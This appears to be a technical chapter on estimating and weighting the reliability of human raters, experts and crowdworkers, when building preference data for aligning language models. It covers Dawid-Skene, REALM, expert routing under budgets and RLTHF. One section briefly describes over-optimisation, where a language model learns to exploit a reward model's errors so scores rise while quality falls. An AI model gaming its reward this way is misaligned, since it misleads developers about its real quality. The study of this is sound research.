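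Many judgements have no single right answer, such as which of two accurate explanations is kinder. Shapley and Grofman suggest defining the correct choice as the one that a majority of an infinitely large population would make. This is reasonable if the developer wants to know what the public prefers, but a test based on it rewards raters for predicting majority opinion. It would give a low weight to raters chosen for their unusual experience. If a question has a right answer that nobody knows yet, the developer has to estimate accuracy from the pattern of agreement among raters.

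## Setting weights when no answers are known

Without gold questions, a developer can still estimate raters' accuracy by comparing their ratings with one another. The usual method, published by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979, estimates the right answers and each rater's error rate together. Several recent methods for language models build on the same idea. A serious weakness of this approach is that if most raters make the same mistake, it can mark the mistake as the right answer and score an expert who avoided it as inaccurate.

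### Estimating answers and accuracy together

Suppose a pharmacist and two crowdworkers compare the same 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is correct. All three agree on 45 pairs. Each crowdworker is alone in disagreeing on 21, and the pharmacist is alone on 13. The Dawid-Skene method then works like this:

1. Guess the correct answers by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of these guesses that the rater matched. The pharmacist matched 87 and each crowdworker 79.
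3. Re-estimate the answers using log-odds weights based on these accuracies. On the 13 pairs where the crowdworkers outvoted the pharmacist, their combined weight is 2.65 and hers is 1.90, so they have a 68% chance of being right.
4. Return to step 2, but count agreement with an answer that is 68% likely to be correct as 0.68 of a match. The new accuracies are 85% for the pharmacist and 74% for each crowdworker. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

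On the seventh pass, the pharmacist's answers to those 13 pairs become more likely to be right than the crowdworkers'. Her estimated accuracy settles at 90% and theirs at 70%, which gives her answer a 62% chance of being right when both crowdworkers disagree with her.

The method can reverse the majority because the pharmacist agrees with each crowdworker on 66 pairs, while the crowdworkers agree with each other on only 58. If raters make mistakes independently, and raters $j$ and $k$ agree on a share $a_{jk}$ of the pairs, their accuracies satisfy

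$$(2p_j-1)(2p_k-1) = 2a_{jk}-1.$$

Three raters give three of these equations, enough to solve for their three accuracies. But the equations have another solution, in which the pharmacist is right 10% of the time and the crowdworkers 30%. Starting from a majority vote steers the method towards the solution in which most raters are better than chance.

The full method allows more than two possible answers and estimates a table of errors for each rater. Let $C^{(k)}_{ab}$ be the probability that rater $k$ gives answer $b$ when $a$ is correct, $y_{ik}$ the rater's answer to item $i$, and $\pi_a$ the overall share of items for which $a$ is correct. The two repeated steps are

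$$\gamma_i(a) = \frac{\pi_a\prod_k C^{(k)}_{a,\,y_{ik}}}{\sum_{a'}\pi_{a'}\prod_k C^{(k)}_{a',\,y_{ik}}}, \qquad C^{(k)}_{ab} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ik}=b}\gamma_i(a)}{\sum_i\gamma_i(a)}.$$

Here $\gamma_i(a)$ is the estimated probability that $a$ is the correct answer to item $i$, and the sums for rater $k$ cover only the items that rater judged. The method also updates $\pi_a$ on each pass, using the average of $\gamma_i(a)$. The table can show a rater's habits, such as calling too many pairs a tie, that a single accuracy figure does not show.

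*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared Dawid-Skene with a simpler rule, using simulated raters who checked the categories of shop products. The simpler rule kept a running reliability score for each rater and added up the scores of the raters on each side. It barely improved on majority vote, while Dawid-Skene recovered the correct labels much better.

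Dawid-Skene assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every item with the same correct answer. Whitehill and colleagues added item difficulty in 2009. In their model, a rater with ability $a_k$ answers item $i$ correctly with probability $\sigma(a_k b_i)$, where $b_i$ is close to zero for a very hard item and larger for an easier one. When $b_i = 1$, an expert with $a_k = 2.2$ is right 90% of the time and a crowdworker with $a_k = 0.41$ is right 60% of the time. When $b_i = 0.2$, their accuracies fall to 61% and 52%. An apparent mistake on a hard item therefore lowers a rater's estimated ability less than one on an easy item, which protects experts who receive the hardest questions.

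### Reliability-weighted DPO

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use Dawid-Skene to prepare preference pairs for DPO. They use it to determine which answer in each pair counts as preferred, then weight the pair according to how much the reliable raters agreed.

Each rater votes for A, B or a tie. The rater's reliability is the average chance of voting correctly across those three cases, according to the Dawid-Skene table. If a tie is the likeliest verdict, the method drops the pair. For each remaining pair, let $P$ be the share of the non-tie votes that went to A, with each vote weighted by the rater's reliability. The pair's weight $\tilde s$ is

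$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad \tilde s = \tfrac12\Big(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda}+1\Big),$$

and it multiplies the pair's term in the DPO loss. The agreement score $s$ is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, while $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight responds to agreement.

With $\lambda = 1$, weights range only from 0.50 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote. Suppose three crowdworkers with reliabilities of 0.6 prefer the dangerous ibuprofen answer and a pharmacist with a reliability of 0.8 prefers the safe one. The crowdworkers have 69% of the weighted vote, so the pair's weight is 0.55. If Dawid-Skene labels the dangerous answer as preferred, the model still learns to prefer it, although the pharmacist's dissent gives the pair 37% less influence than a unanimous vote would.

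The team trained on human ratings from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, some of them experts in the subject. HelpSteer2 supplied another 11,824 pairs but doesn't identify its annotators, so the team treated each of the six positions in HelpSteer2's lists of ratings as one person, although different people may have filled the same position.

On MultiPref, the method raised Llama 3 8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests with an LLM judge, from 43.7% with ordinary DPO to 46.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference copy of the model. With SimPO, the method raised Qwen's win rate on AlpacaEval, which also uses an LLM judge, from 69.1% to 85.4%.

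Most of Llama's gain on Arena-Hard came from the revised labels. The win rate was 45.4% without the pair weights but 42.5% without the Dawid-Skene step, which is lower than with ordinary DPO. Some of the benefit may come from removing close comparisons, because Dawid-Skene raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%. When Huang and colleagues instead removed the pairs annotators said they were least confident about, ordinary DPO reached 45.2% on Arena-Hard, though it improved much less on AlpacaEval.

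These results don't show that the method gives experts more say, because the published reliability scores for MultiPref, which average 0.65, don't separate experts from other annotators. Scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to people who had rated very few pairs, and busy specialists are likely to rate few. A developer could shrink these people's scores towards a group average, as with scores on gold questions.

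Huang and colleagues' formula has no term for difficulty, so a rater who receives more ambiguous pairs than others may get a lower score, although they say their scores don't unfairly penalise such raters. The data also record judgements of helpfulness, and some disagreement about helpfulness isn't error.

### One expertise number per rater

Dawid-Skene needs several raters to judge each item, which is expensive when one of them is a specialist. Other methods can compare raters who judged different items, because they use one model to predict the answers to all the items.

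Crowd-BT adapts the Bradley-Terry formula for a group of raters who compare a fixed set of items. Each item has a score, and each rater $k$ has a probability $q_k$ of reporting the choice that the scores imply. If the scores of answers A and B are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that this rater picks A is

$$P_k(A \succ B) = q_k\,\sigma(r_A-r_B) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(r_B-r_A).$$

With the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.4, ordinary Bradley-Terry gives a 69% chance of choosing A. The chance is 65% for a rater with $q_k = 0.9$. For a rater with $q_k = 0.5$, it is 50% whatever the scores. A rater's choices therefore affect the scores less as $q_k$ approaches one half. If $q_k$ falls below one half, a vote for A counts as evidence for B.

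*REALM*, by Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, uses a similar formula to train a language model on questions with a fixed list of $K$ possible answers. It replaces the item scores with the model's own predictions. If the model gives answer $b$ a probability of $P_\theta(b)$, the probability that rater $k$ gives that answer is

$$P_k(b) = \beta_k P_\theta(b) + \frac{1-\beta_k}{K}.$$

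The expertise number $\beta_k$ runs from 0, for someone who answers at random, to 1, for someone whose answers follow the model's predictions. Training adjusts the model and every rater's $\beta_k$ together to make the observed answers as probable as possible. A rater's $\beta_k$ rises when the model gives their answer a higher probability than random guessing would, and their later answers then affect the model more. With two possible answers, the formula matches Crowd-BT's with $\beta_k = 2q_k-1$, except that REALM can't invert a rater's votes.

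The team tested REALM on real crowdworkers' labels for personal attacks, toxicity and the sentiment of film reviews. With one label per item, accuracy at detecting personal attacks rose from 84.7% with ordinary training to 92.4% with REALM. With every available label, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for a model trained on Dawid-Skene labels. These conditions favoured REALM because the team built each pool of raters from those who agreed most and least with the known answers. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters of similar quality labelled emotions, REALM brought no clear benefit.

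REALM's estimates are less reliable for two-way choices, the kind recorded in preference pairs. In a test with simulated raters, Ghiasvand and colleagues gave one rater an accuracy of 90%. On four tasks with three to five possible answers, REALM learned values between 0.81 and 0.99 for raters this accurate. On a task with two possible answers, it learned values between 0.28 and 0.44. The correct value would be 0.8, because a rater who guessed at random on the other 20% would get half of those right. If the model's predictions were otherwise perfect, a value of 0.28 would imply an accuracy of 64%.

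Less accurate raters still received lower numbers. Ghiasvand and colleagues recommend using the numbers to decide whom to trust more, rather than as estimates of accuracy. They didn't test REALM on preference pairs, and it can't yet train a model on free-text answers. REALM also gives each rater one number for a whole task, although a rater's expertise may vary by subject.

### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a rater

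Someone who misreads the instructions and always picks the worse answer gives useful information, provided the developer knows to reverse it. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater a trust value $\alpha_k$ that can be negative:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r_A-r_B)\big).$$

If the gap between the scores is 0.8, a rater with a trust value of 1 has a 69% chance of picking A. The chance is 50% at a trust value of 0 and 31% at −1. During training, trust rises if a rater usually agrees with the reward model, moves towards zero if their choices look random, and becomes negative if they usually disagree.

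Under both this formula and Crowd-BT's, a good rater is less likely to choose wrongly as the gap between the scores grows. Under this formula, the chance of a wrong choice falls towards zero, which suits raters who err only on close cases. Crowd-BT's formula suits raters who occasionally click the wrong button even when the better answer is obvious, because the chance of a wrong choice never falls below $1-q_k$.

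Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the ratings alone can't show which version is right. To resolve this, Hosseini and colleagues start every score at zero and give all raters equal trust, so that the first update follows the majority.

The experiments used only simulated raters, and the full tests involved controlling simulated robots rather than training language models. In a simplified test with three reliable raters and one "reversed" rater, who tended to choose the worse option, the method learned the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, it learned the wrong direction every time. Across mixtures of ten raters, it succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones.

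Human experts and crowdworkers are rarely wrong about everything, so negative trust values will usually be less useful than in these simulations. When a simulated rater reversed only some choices, the method gave that rater either no weight or slightly positive trust. It could likewise give no weight to a crowdworker with a misconception about one drug, but it couldn't separate that person's correct ratings of other drugs from the wrong ones.

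### Inferring whether ordinary users are paying attention

Chatbot users ask their own questions, so a developer can't easily give many of them the same item or include gold questions. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose showing each user answers from two models, one of which is known to be better. Attentive users should choose the better model's answers more often than those who click at random.

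If a fully attentive person would prefer the stronger model's answer in a share $\mu$ of comparisons, user $k$ picks it with probability

$$P_k = \tfrac12+\eta_k\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big).$$

The attentiveness $\eta_k$ runs from 0 to 1 and has the same role as REALM's expertise number in a two-way choice. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies among users. The developer then gives the least attentive users zero weight and everyone else equal weight.

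For example, suppose $\mu$ is 0.74 and each user makes 50 comparisons. A fully attentive user would choose the stronger model 37 times on average, and someone guessing would choose it 25 times. A user who chooses it 31 times has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5, but 31 is within two standard deviations of both averages. Fifty comparisons are therefore too few to classify many users with confidence.

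Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 comparisons, with a reward model making the attentive users' choices. When $\mu$ was 0.74, keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version from 60% to 64%. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%. When both answers came from the same model, filtering had no effect because attentive users had no reason to prefer one side.

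The experiments assumed that $\mu$ is known and the same for everybody. Cai and Li suggest estimating it from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts, so the method still needs some trusted judgements. Both models may also answer a chemist's specialised questions equally badly. The chemist would then choose the stronger model about half the time and look inattentive, even after reading every answer carefully. Grouping users by subject and estimating $\mu$ for each group would reduce this problem.

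### Weights based on self-consistency

Another approach, like the CWS index, compares raters with themselves. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving raters some of the same items twice and measuring how often they repeat their judgement. It also proposes checking whether each rater's judgements change when the wording or the order of the answers changes, and whether each rater takes similar positions on related questions. A rater's weight could be the average or the lowest of these four measures, and would multiply that rater's part of the reward-model loss.

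Some people give the same item very different ratings when they see it again. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250.

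Consistency limits how accurate a rater can be. If a rater makes the same two-way choice a share $c$ of the time, and doesn't remember the earlier answer, their accuracy is at most

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}.$$

Someone who repeats 82% of their choices can therefore be right at most 90% of the time. The formula sets no useful minimum, because a rater can be consistently wrong. Consistency also doesn't show whether someone interprets the criteria differently from other raters. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative when others take it to mean supportive.

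The paper doesn't test whether these weights improve a reward model and leaves the question open. It does examine how consistency affects group verdicts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

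The consistency measure behind those results is questionable, because PluriHarms didn't ask people to rate the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead measured how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm, so a careful rater who rated a request for prevention advice differently from a request for instructions could look inconsistent. The results show that the choice of raters affects the verdict, but not that the more consistent half judged better.

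### How a majority can silence an expert

Suppose three crowdworkers and an expert answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. The expert gets all ten right. The crowdworkers share a misconception, so they all get the same six right and the same four wrong.

Dawid-Skene starts with the majority vote, which gives the wrong answer to those four questions. It then scores each rater against the majority answers, so each crowdworker gets 100% and the expert gets 60%. The next pass therefore gives the crowdworkers even more weight, the answers stay the same, and the method stops.

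The log-odds formula would give the crowdworkers infinite weights. Adding an imaginary right and wrong answer to each person's record gives every crowdworker a weight of 2.40 and the expert 0.34. Her share of the total weight falls from 25% in an ordinary vote to less than 5%. If she and one crowdworker disagree with the other two crowdworkers on a later question, an equal vote is tied, but the estimated weights favour the other two by 4.80 to 2.73.

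The method has reason to prefer this explanation if the crowdworkers really do make mistakes independently. If the majority is right, one person made four mistakes. If the expert is right, three people each made four, and all on the same questions. The pattern of a rater with 60% accuracy who gets these particular six right and four wrong has a probability of

$$0.6^6 \times 0.4^4 \approx 0.0012.$$

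Dawid-Skene counts this probability once if the majority is right and multiplies three such probabilities together if the expert is right. The ratings therefore appear about 700,000 times as likely under the wrong explanation, that the majority is right. In the earlier example, the pharmacist's rating outweighed the majority because the two crowdworkers' mistakes were independent.

With more shared mistakes, the method could give the expert a negative weight. If the crowdworkers were wrong together on six of the ten questions, she would match the majority only 40% of the time, and her estimated weight would be −0.41. Her vote for a right answer would then count as evidence against that answer. Self-consistency weights would do less damage. All four people would probably repeat their answers, so they would have equal weights. The majority would still win on the disputed questions, but the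 expert would keep a quarter of the vote.

Ghiasvand and colleagues produced a similar collapse by combining one simulated rater who was right 90% of the time with two who were right 10% of the time. On a science quiz with four choices per question, a model trained on Dawid-Skene labels was right 19.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Training on majority-vote labels gave 43.0%, and REALM gave 56.6%. Real crowdworkers are seldom wrong 90% of the time across a whole task, but they may be wrong that often on a narrow group of questions about a common misconception.

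### Protecting the expert

Gold questions can correct the estimates if they include some that the crowdworkers get wrong. In the example, fixing the answers to the six questions everyone agrees on would change nothing. If the developer looks up two of the four disputed answers, the expert and each crowdworker match eight of the ten answers. The crowdworkers still outvote her on the other two, and the method converges on a 91% chance that they are right.

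With three disputed answers fixed, the expert matches nine and each crowdworker seven. The crowdworkers' answer to the remaining disputed question initially has a 59% chance of being right, but further passes favour the expert's answer. A few gold questions chosen at random may therefore help little. It is better to look up the answers to questions on which a validated expert disagrees with the crowd, or to set the weights from gold questions alone.

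A developer can also start the method from a prior that favours validated experts, rather than from a majority vote. If earlier test results suggest 90% accuracy for the expert and 60% for each crowdworker, the expert's weight of 2.20 exceeds the crowdworkers' combined 1.22, and the method chooses her answers on the first pass.

The prior has to be strong enough that later passes don't override it. If it counts as 20 earlier questions per person, the crowdworkers' agreement gradually raises their estimated accuracy until the method accepts their answers. If it counts as 40, the method settles on a 62% chance that the expert is right. A prior this strong should come from a proper test, because it would give a mistaken expert the same advantage.

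REALM can also use what the language model learned before training on the ratings. In a simulation with two possible answers, one reliable rater and two who were usually wrong, REALM's largest model was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for ordinary training. The language model probably favoured the right answers at the start, which would have helped REALM identify the reliable rater.

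But success depended on learning the raters' expertise quickly. When Ghiasvand and colleagues slowed that part of training with a smaller model, accuracy fell from about 66% to about 40% because the model learned the wrong answers first. A developer without known answers would struggle to tell which speed had worked. The language model may also share the crowd's misconception, especially if that misconception is common in its training text.

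Modelling shared errors addresses the cause directly. If the developer treats the three crowdworkers as one voter, the two explanations become equally likely, because each requires one voter to make four mistakes. Looking up one disputed answer is then enough to favour the expert on the other three.

The developer must first find out whose mistakes are related. Agreement alone can't show this, since three very accurate people would also agree on everything, but checking their answers against known ones can. If three people each missed four out of ten questions at random, the chance that all three would miss the same four is 1 in 44,100, so that result would be strong evidence that their mistakes have a shared source.

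If only some of the crowdworkers' mistakes are related, treating them all as one voter would throw away useful independent judgements. A rough compromise is to divide each person's weight by $1+(n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the size of the group and $\rho$ is the correlation between its members' errors. Three crowdworkers with a correlation of 0.5 would then count as one and a half independent voters. Estimating $\rho$ also requires known answers, but far fewer than testing every rater separately, because the developer can use one estimate for the whole group.

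## Deciding which answers need an expert

If an evaluator has the same weight in every subject, that weight will be too high in some subjects and too low in others. Suppose a cardiologist is right 90% of the time about heart drugs but only 60% of the time about tax, while crowdworkers are right 60% of the time about both. If her gold questions covered the two subjects equally, her measured accuracy would be 75% and her log-odds weight 1.10. She would then outvote two crowdworkers on tax, even though each is as accurate as she is. Three crowdworkers, with a combined weight of 1.22, would outvote her on heart drugs, where her weight should be 2.20.

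Separate weights for each subject would solve this, but they leave less evidence for each weight. A rater who answers 200 gold questions across 22 subjects answers about nine per subject. The developer can shrink each score towards the average for people with the same qualification in the same subject. Suppose cardiologists average 85% on heart drugs and 60% on tax, and the developer counts each average as 20 questions. A cardiologist who gets all nine heart drug questions and seven of the nine tax questions right would then have adjusted accuracies of 90% and 66%, and weights of 2.16 and 0.64.

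Weights apply only to ratings already given. Experts have little time, so a developer also has to decide whom to ask about which answers.

### The expertise problem

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, set out this difficulty formally. Their formula works like the one for trust values, except that a rater's reliability, $\beta_k(A,B)$, depends on the comparison as well as the person:

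$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_k(A,B)\,(r_A-r_B)\big).$$

If one answer scores 0.8 higher than another, a cardiologist whose reliability is 3 on heart drugs and 0.2 on tax would pick the better answer 92% of the time on heart drugs and 54% of the time on tax. The expertise problem is how a developer who doesn't know these reliabilities in advance should choose raters and comparisons to produce the best-trained system.

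Daniels-Koch and Freedman used four simulated raters and two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk. Each rater was reliable on clips from one region of the possible movements and less reliable further away. They compared choosing a rater at random with always choosing the most reliable one for the clips in question. Choosing the most reliable rater raised the average final reward over five runs from 396 to 756 on the pole task and from 259 to 890 on the walking task. Results on the pole task varied so much between runs that the improvement could be partly luck, but the improvement on the walking task is clear.

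Some comparisons had no good rater because the two clips came from different regions. The same could happen with a question about whether a patient can deduct the cost of a heart drug from their taxes. If one answer is wrong about the drug and the other is wrong about the tax rule, a cardiologist and an accountant will each notice only one of the errors. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried choosing pairs of similar clips to avoid such comparisons. With the most reliable rater judging, this raised the walking reward to 950 but lowered the pole reward to 580, possibly because the system often learned little from similar clips. For language models, it may be better to have each specialist judge only the part of the answer they understand.

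In the simulation, the software had access to each rater's reliability on every comparison. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say this would not be feasible with real people, and that their early attempts to solve the full problem suggested it was hard. Their results therefore show how much a developer could gain from knowing each rater's expertise, without accounting for the resources needed to learn it.

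### When a less reliable rater is more informative

The most reliable rater isn't always the best one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two options, one slightly better than the other. A perfect rater always picks the better option, which shows which one is better but not by how much. A rater who sometimes confuses similar options will occasionally pick the worse one, and the rate of these mistakes shows that the gap is small.

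A standard measure of how much one choice reveals about a gap of size $d$ is

$$I = \beta^2\,\sigma(\beta d)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta d)\big).$$

For a gap of 0.8, a rater with a reliability of 10 is right 99.97% of the time and provides 0.034 units of information. A rater with a reliability of 3 is right 92% of the time and provides 0.69, about 20 times as much.

Barnett and colleagues tested this with 21 simulated raters who compared restaurants. Choosing the most informative rater for each question gave more accurate estimates than always choosing the most reliable one. The method started with highly reliable raters to establish which features people liked, then moved to less reliable raters to measure how much people liked those features.

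This advantage depends on mistakes becoming rarer as the gap grows. Crowdworkers who think a dangerous drug combination is safe may choose the wrong answer however large the gap is, so the frequency of their mistakes isn't a useful measure of its size. The result supports including competent raters of varying precision, but it is a poor reason to send medical questions to people who don't know medicine. Barnett and colleagues also assumed that each rater's reliability was available to the software and was the same on every question.

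*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) added the cost of asking and the choice of when to ask. The software keeps a running estimate of how good each option is. At each step, it simulates where acting on that estimate or asking a particular rater might lead, then chooses between them. In one test, it recommended conferences to a student and could ask three simulated professors which types of paper were most relevant. The software earned more reward when it could choose which professor to ask than when it got one at random.

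It also beat methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. That comparison overstates its advantage, because those methods based their estimates on a professor who would pick the better type of paper at most 52% of the time, given the relevance scores in the paper's example.

A second test replaced the raters with COVID-19 tests of varying price and accuracy in a simulated vaccine trial. A strategy that never paid for a test earned slightly more on average than active selection, but it didn't learn which vaccine worked best. A developer who counts only the immediate cost of expert ratings could likewise avoid them and fail to learn which answers are best. Active selection needs a short list of options whose values it can track exactly, so it would need major changes to work with free-text answers.

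In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) modeled each rater's reliability separately for each subject. They chose the combination of comparison and rater that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward model. They tested this on PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, with raters in 14 groups, questions in 22 topics and a budget of 5,000 labels.

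The resulting reward models picked the best of two to four answers to each question. People had rated the chosen answers 69.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 68.7 when Liu and colleagues selected comparisons and raters at random. When the software selected labels in batches of 100 instead of 50, the difference fell to half a point. These gains were statistically significant but small, and the groups were not made up of verified experts.

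Liu and colleagues also had to estimate the reliabilities from existing preference data, which a developer starting from nothing would have to buy. To make the estimates possible, they fixed every group's reliability on one topic at 1. This assumes all groups are equally reliable on that topic, which would be a bad assumption if the topic were medicine and one group were doctors.

### Routing under a budget

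Routing means deciding which items go to which kind of rater. Suppose a cheap rater, such as a crowdworker or an LLM judge, would label pair $i$ correctly with probability $q_i$, and an expert would do so with probability $p_i$. If a correct label is worth $v_i$ and the expert costs $c_i$ more, the expected gain per extra dollar is

$$g_i = \frac{v_i\,(p_i-q_i)}{c_i}.$$

The developer sends the pairs with the highest $g_i$ to experts until the money runs out.

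The formula shows why disagreement among cheap raters is an unreliable signal of when to ask an expert. When cheap raters split evenly over two poems, an expert may be no more likely to be right, in which case the gain is zero. But an expert's label could be very valuable even when cheap raters all agree, for example that ibuprofen is safe with a blood-pressure drug. A router therefore has to predict how much the expert would improve the label, which is harder than measuring how unsure the cheap raters are.

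*Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues (2024), applied this idea to preference data by predicting which items would benefit from a human label rather than a model's. But human labellers differ in expertise, from crowdworkers to specialists such as cardiologists. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that a labelling system must also choose which person or model to ask.

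*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) adds a slower reasoning model as a middle option between accepting a model's quick answer and asking a person to review it. The router estimates whether the quick answer will be good enough and whether the slower model is likely to do better. If both seem unreliable, it sends the item to a person, within a limit on human review set by the developer. The study tested this on an online retailer's labelling work, which had written rules, and counted the human reviewers' decisions as correct. In medicine or law, reviewers may lack the relevant knowledge, so counting their decisions as correct would hide errors that an expert could catch.

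### Sending a model's likely mistakes to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find labels that are probably wrong. The method works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, labels every preference pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels and records how much higher it scores the preferred answer in each pair.
3. The software sorts the pairs by this gap. A large gap means that the label fits the general pattern in the data, while a small or negative one suggests a mistake.
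4. People label a batch of pairs from the low end. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly favours the other answer, the software reverses the label without asking anyone.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the model labels with large gaps, leaving out many of the doubtful ones, and repeats the process.

On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published chat comparisons, GPT-4o's labels matched the human preferences in the test data 74.7% of the time. After people had labelled 6% of the dataset, the reward model matched 89.6% of those preferences. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7% of the dataset. Human labels on randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy only marginally.

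The team then used the reward models to relabel the full datasets and trained language models on them with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results against each model's starting version:

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

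Xu and colleagues think RLTHF beat the fully human labels because it removed noisy ones.

The method also depended on giving human labels extra weight. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, the team gave each human label a weight of 4 by entering it four times, and left out doubtful model labels. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. Without either step, it reached only 75.8% with the same number of human-labelled pairs. Too much weight also hurt, because the reward model began to overfit the few pairs people had labelled.

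These figures show that people need to check only a small share of the data for everyday conversation and summarising. Checking 6% may not be enough in medicine, where the labelling model may make more mistakes and less obvious ones.

RLTHF is also likely to miss systematic mistakes. If GPT-4o consistently mislabelled pairs about one drug interaction, the reward model could learn the error and assign those pairs large gaps. People check only a small sample of large-gap pairs, amounting to fewer than 0.1% of all pairs, or fewer than 100 in a dataset of 100,000. If 1% of the large-gap pairs contained the mistake, even a sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of including none of them. A developer could reduce this risk by reserving part of the expert budget for randomly chosen pairs in high-risk subjects.

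### Correcting the scorer during training

Experts can also improve the reward model while it is being used to train the language model. This matters because the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, a problem called over-optimisation. Its scores then keep rising while its answers start to get worse by an expert's standards.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) proposes training against a cheap scorer until this happens, then using an expert's written comments to update the scorer. In the paper's two tests, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. Each scorer was based on the same model whose work it scored.

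Stronger language models stood in for the human expert, with Claude Opus 4.1 grading the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 grading the plans. Training directly on roughly 100,000 of these grades raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the maximum and measured the share that each cheaper method recovered. Without correction, the cheap scorer recovered 8% of the gain on stories and 39% on plans before quality fell.

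In one version, the stand-in graded 100 new answers after every 50 training steps. If its grades had fallen significantly, training stopped and the stand-in's comments went into a new rubric for the scorer. On stories, this recovered about 35% of the maximum gain with one-fiftieth as many expert grades. On plans, it also recovered about 35%, which was no better than leaving the scorer unchanged.

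Retraining the scorer on the comments worked much better. This version updated the scorer at fixed intervals rather than in response to over-optimisation. On stories, it recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert samples, or all of the gain with three times fewer. On plans, it recovered all of the gain with ten times fewer.

The written comments mattered more than the grades. A scorer trained only on the stand-in's grades became over-optimised within 200 steps after every update. One trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. A panel may therefore get more from an expert's time by asking for reasons as well as a grade.

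In the version that used prompts, asking for comments on the answers where the cheap scorer was least consistent, or disagreed most with the stand-in, worked no better than picking answers at random. Careful selection did help in RLTHF, probably because RLTHF corrects individual labels, while Ye and Benton used a handful of comments to improve general instructions.

The experiments leave open whether human experts could do what Opus did as their stand-in. Opus wrote long, detailed comments on thousands of answers. A person would tire, and even at ten minutes a story would need 500 hours for 3,000 gradings. A panel would have to divide that work, and its members might give the scorer conflicting advice. Human specialists also didn't check whether the final stories and plans were better, so the results show improvement only by Opus's standards. Haiku and Opus come from the same company and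 may judge work in similar ways, so Opus could have found it easier to correct Haiku's scorer than people would.

### What a fixed budget buys

A worked example shows how price and subject knowledge interact. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a team built a large preference dataset, reports that each human-labelled pair cost $0.10 to $0.70. The team had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. The example uses $0.50 for a crowdworker's label and assumes $10 for an expert's, which would pay for five minutes at $120 an hour.

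A developer has $25,000 to label 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 need specialist knowledge. Crowdworkers are right 80% of the time on general pairs and 50% of the time on specialist ones, and their mistakes are independent. Experts are right 90% of the time in their subject but no better than crowdworkers outside it. When several crowdworkers label the same pair, the majority decides.

| Plan | What the money buys | General pairs correct | Specialist pairs correct | All labelled pairs correct |
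|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crowd | Five labels on each pair | 94% | 50% | 90% of 10,000 |
| All expert | One label on each of 2,500 random pairs | 80% | 90% | 81% of 2,500 |
| Mixed | One expert label on each specialist pair, three or five crowd labels on each general pair | 90% | 90% | 90% of 10,000 |

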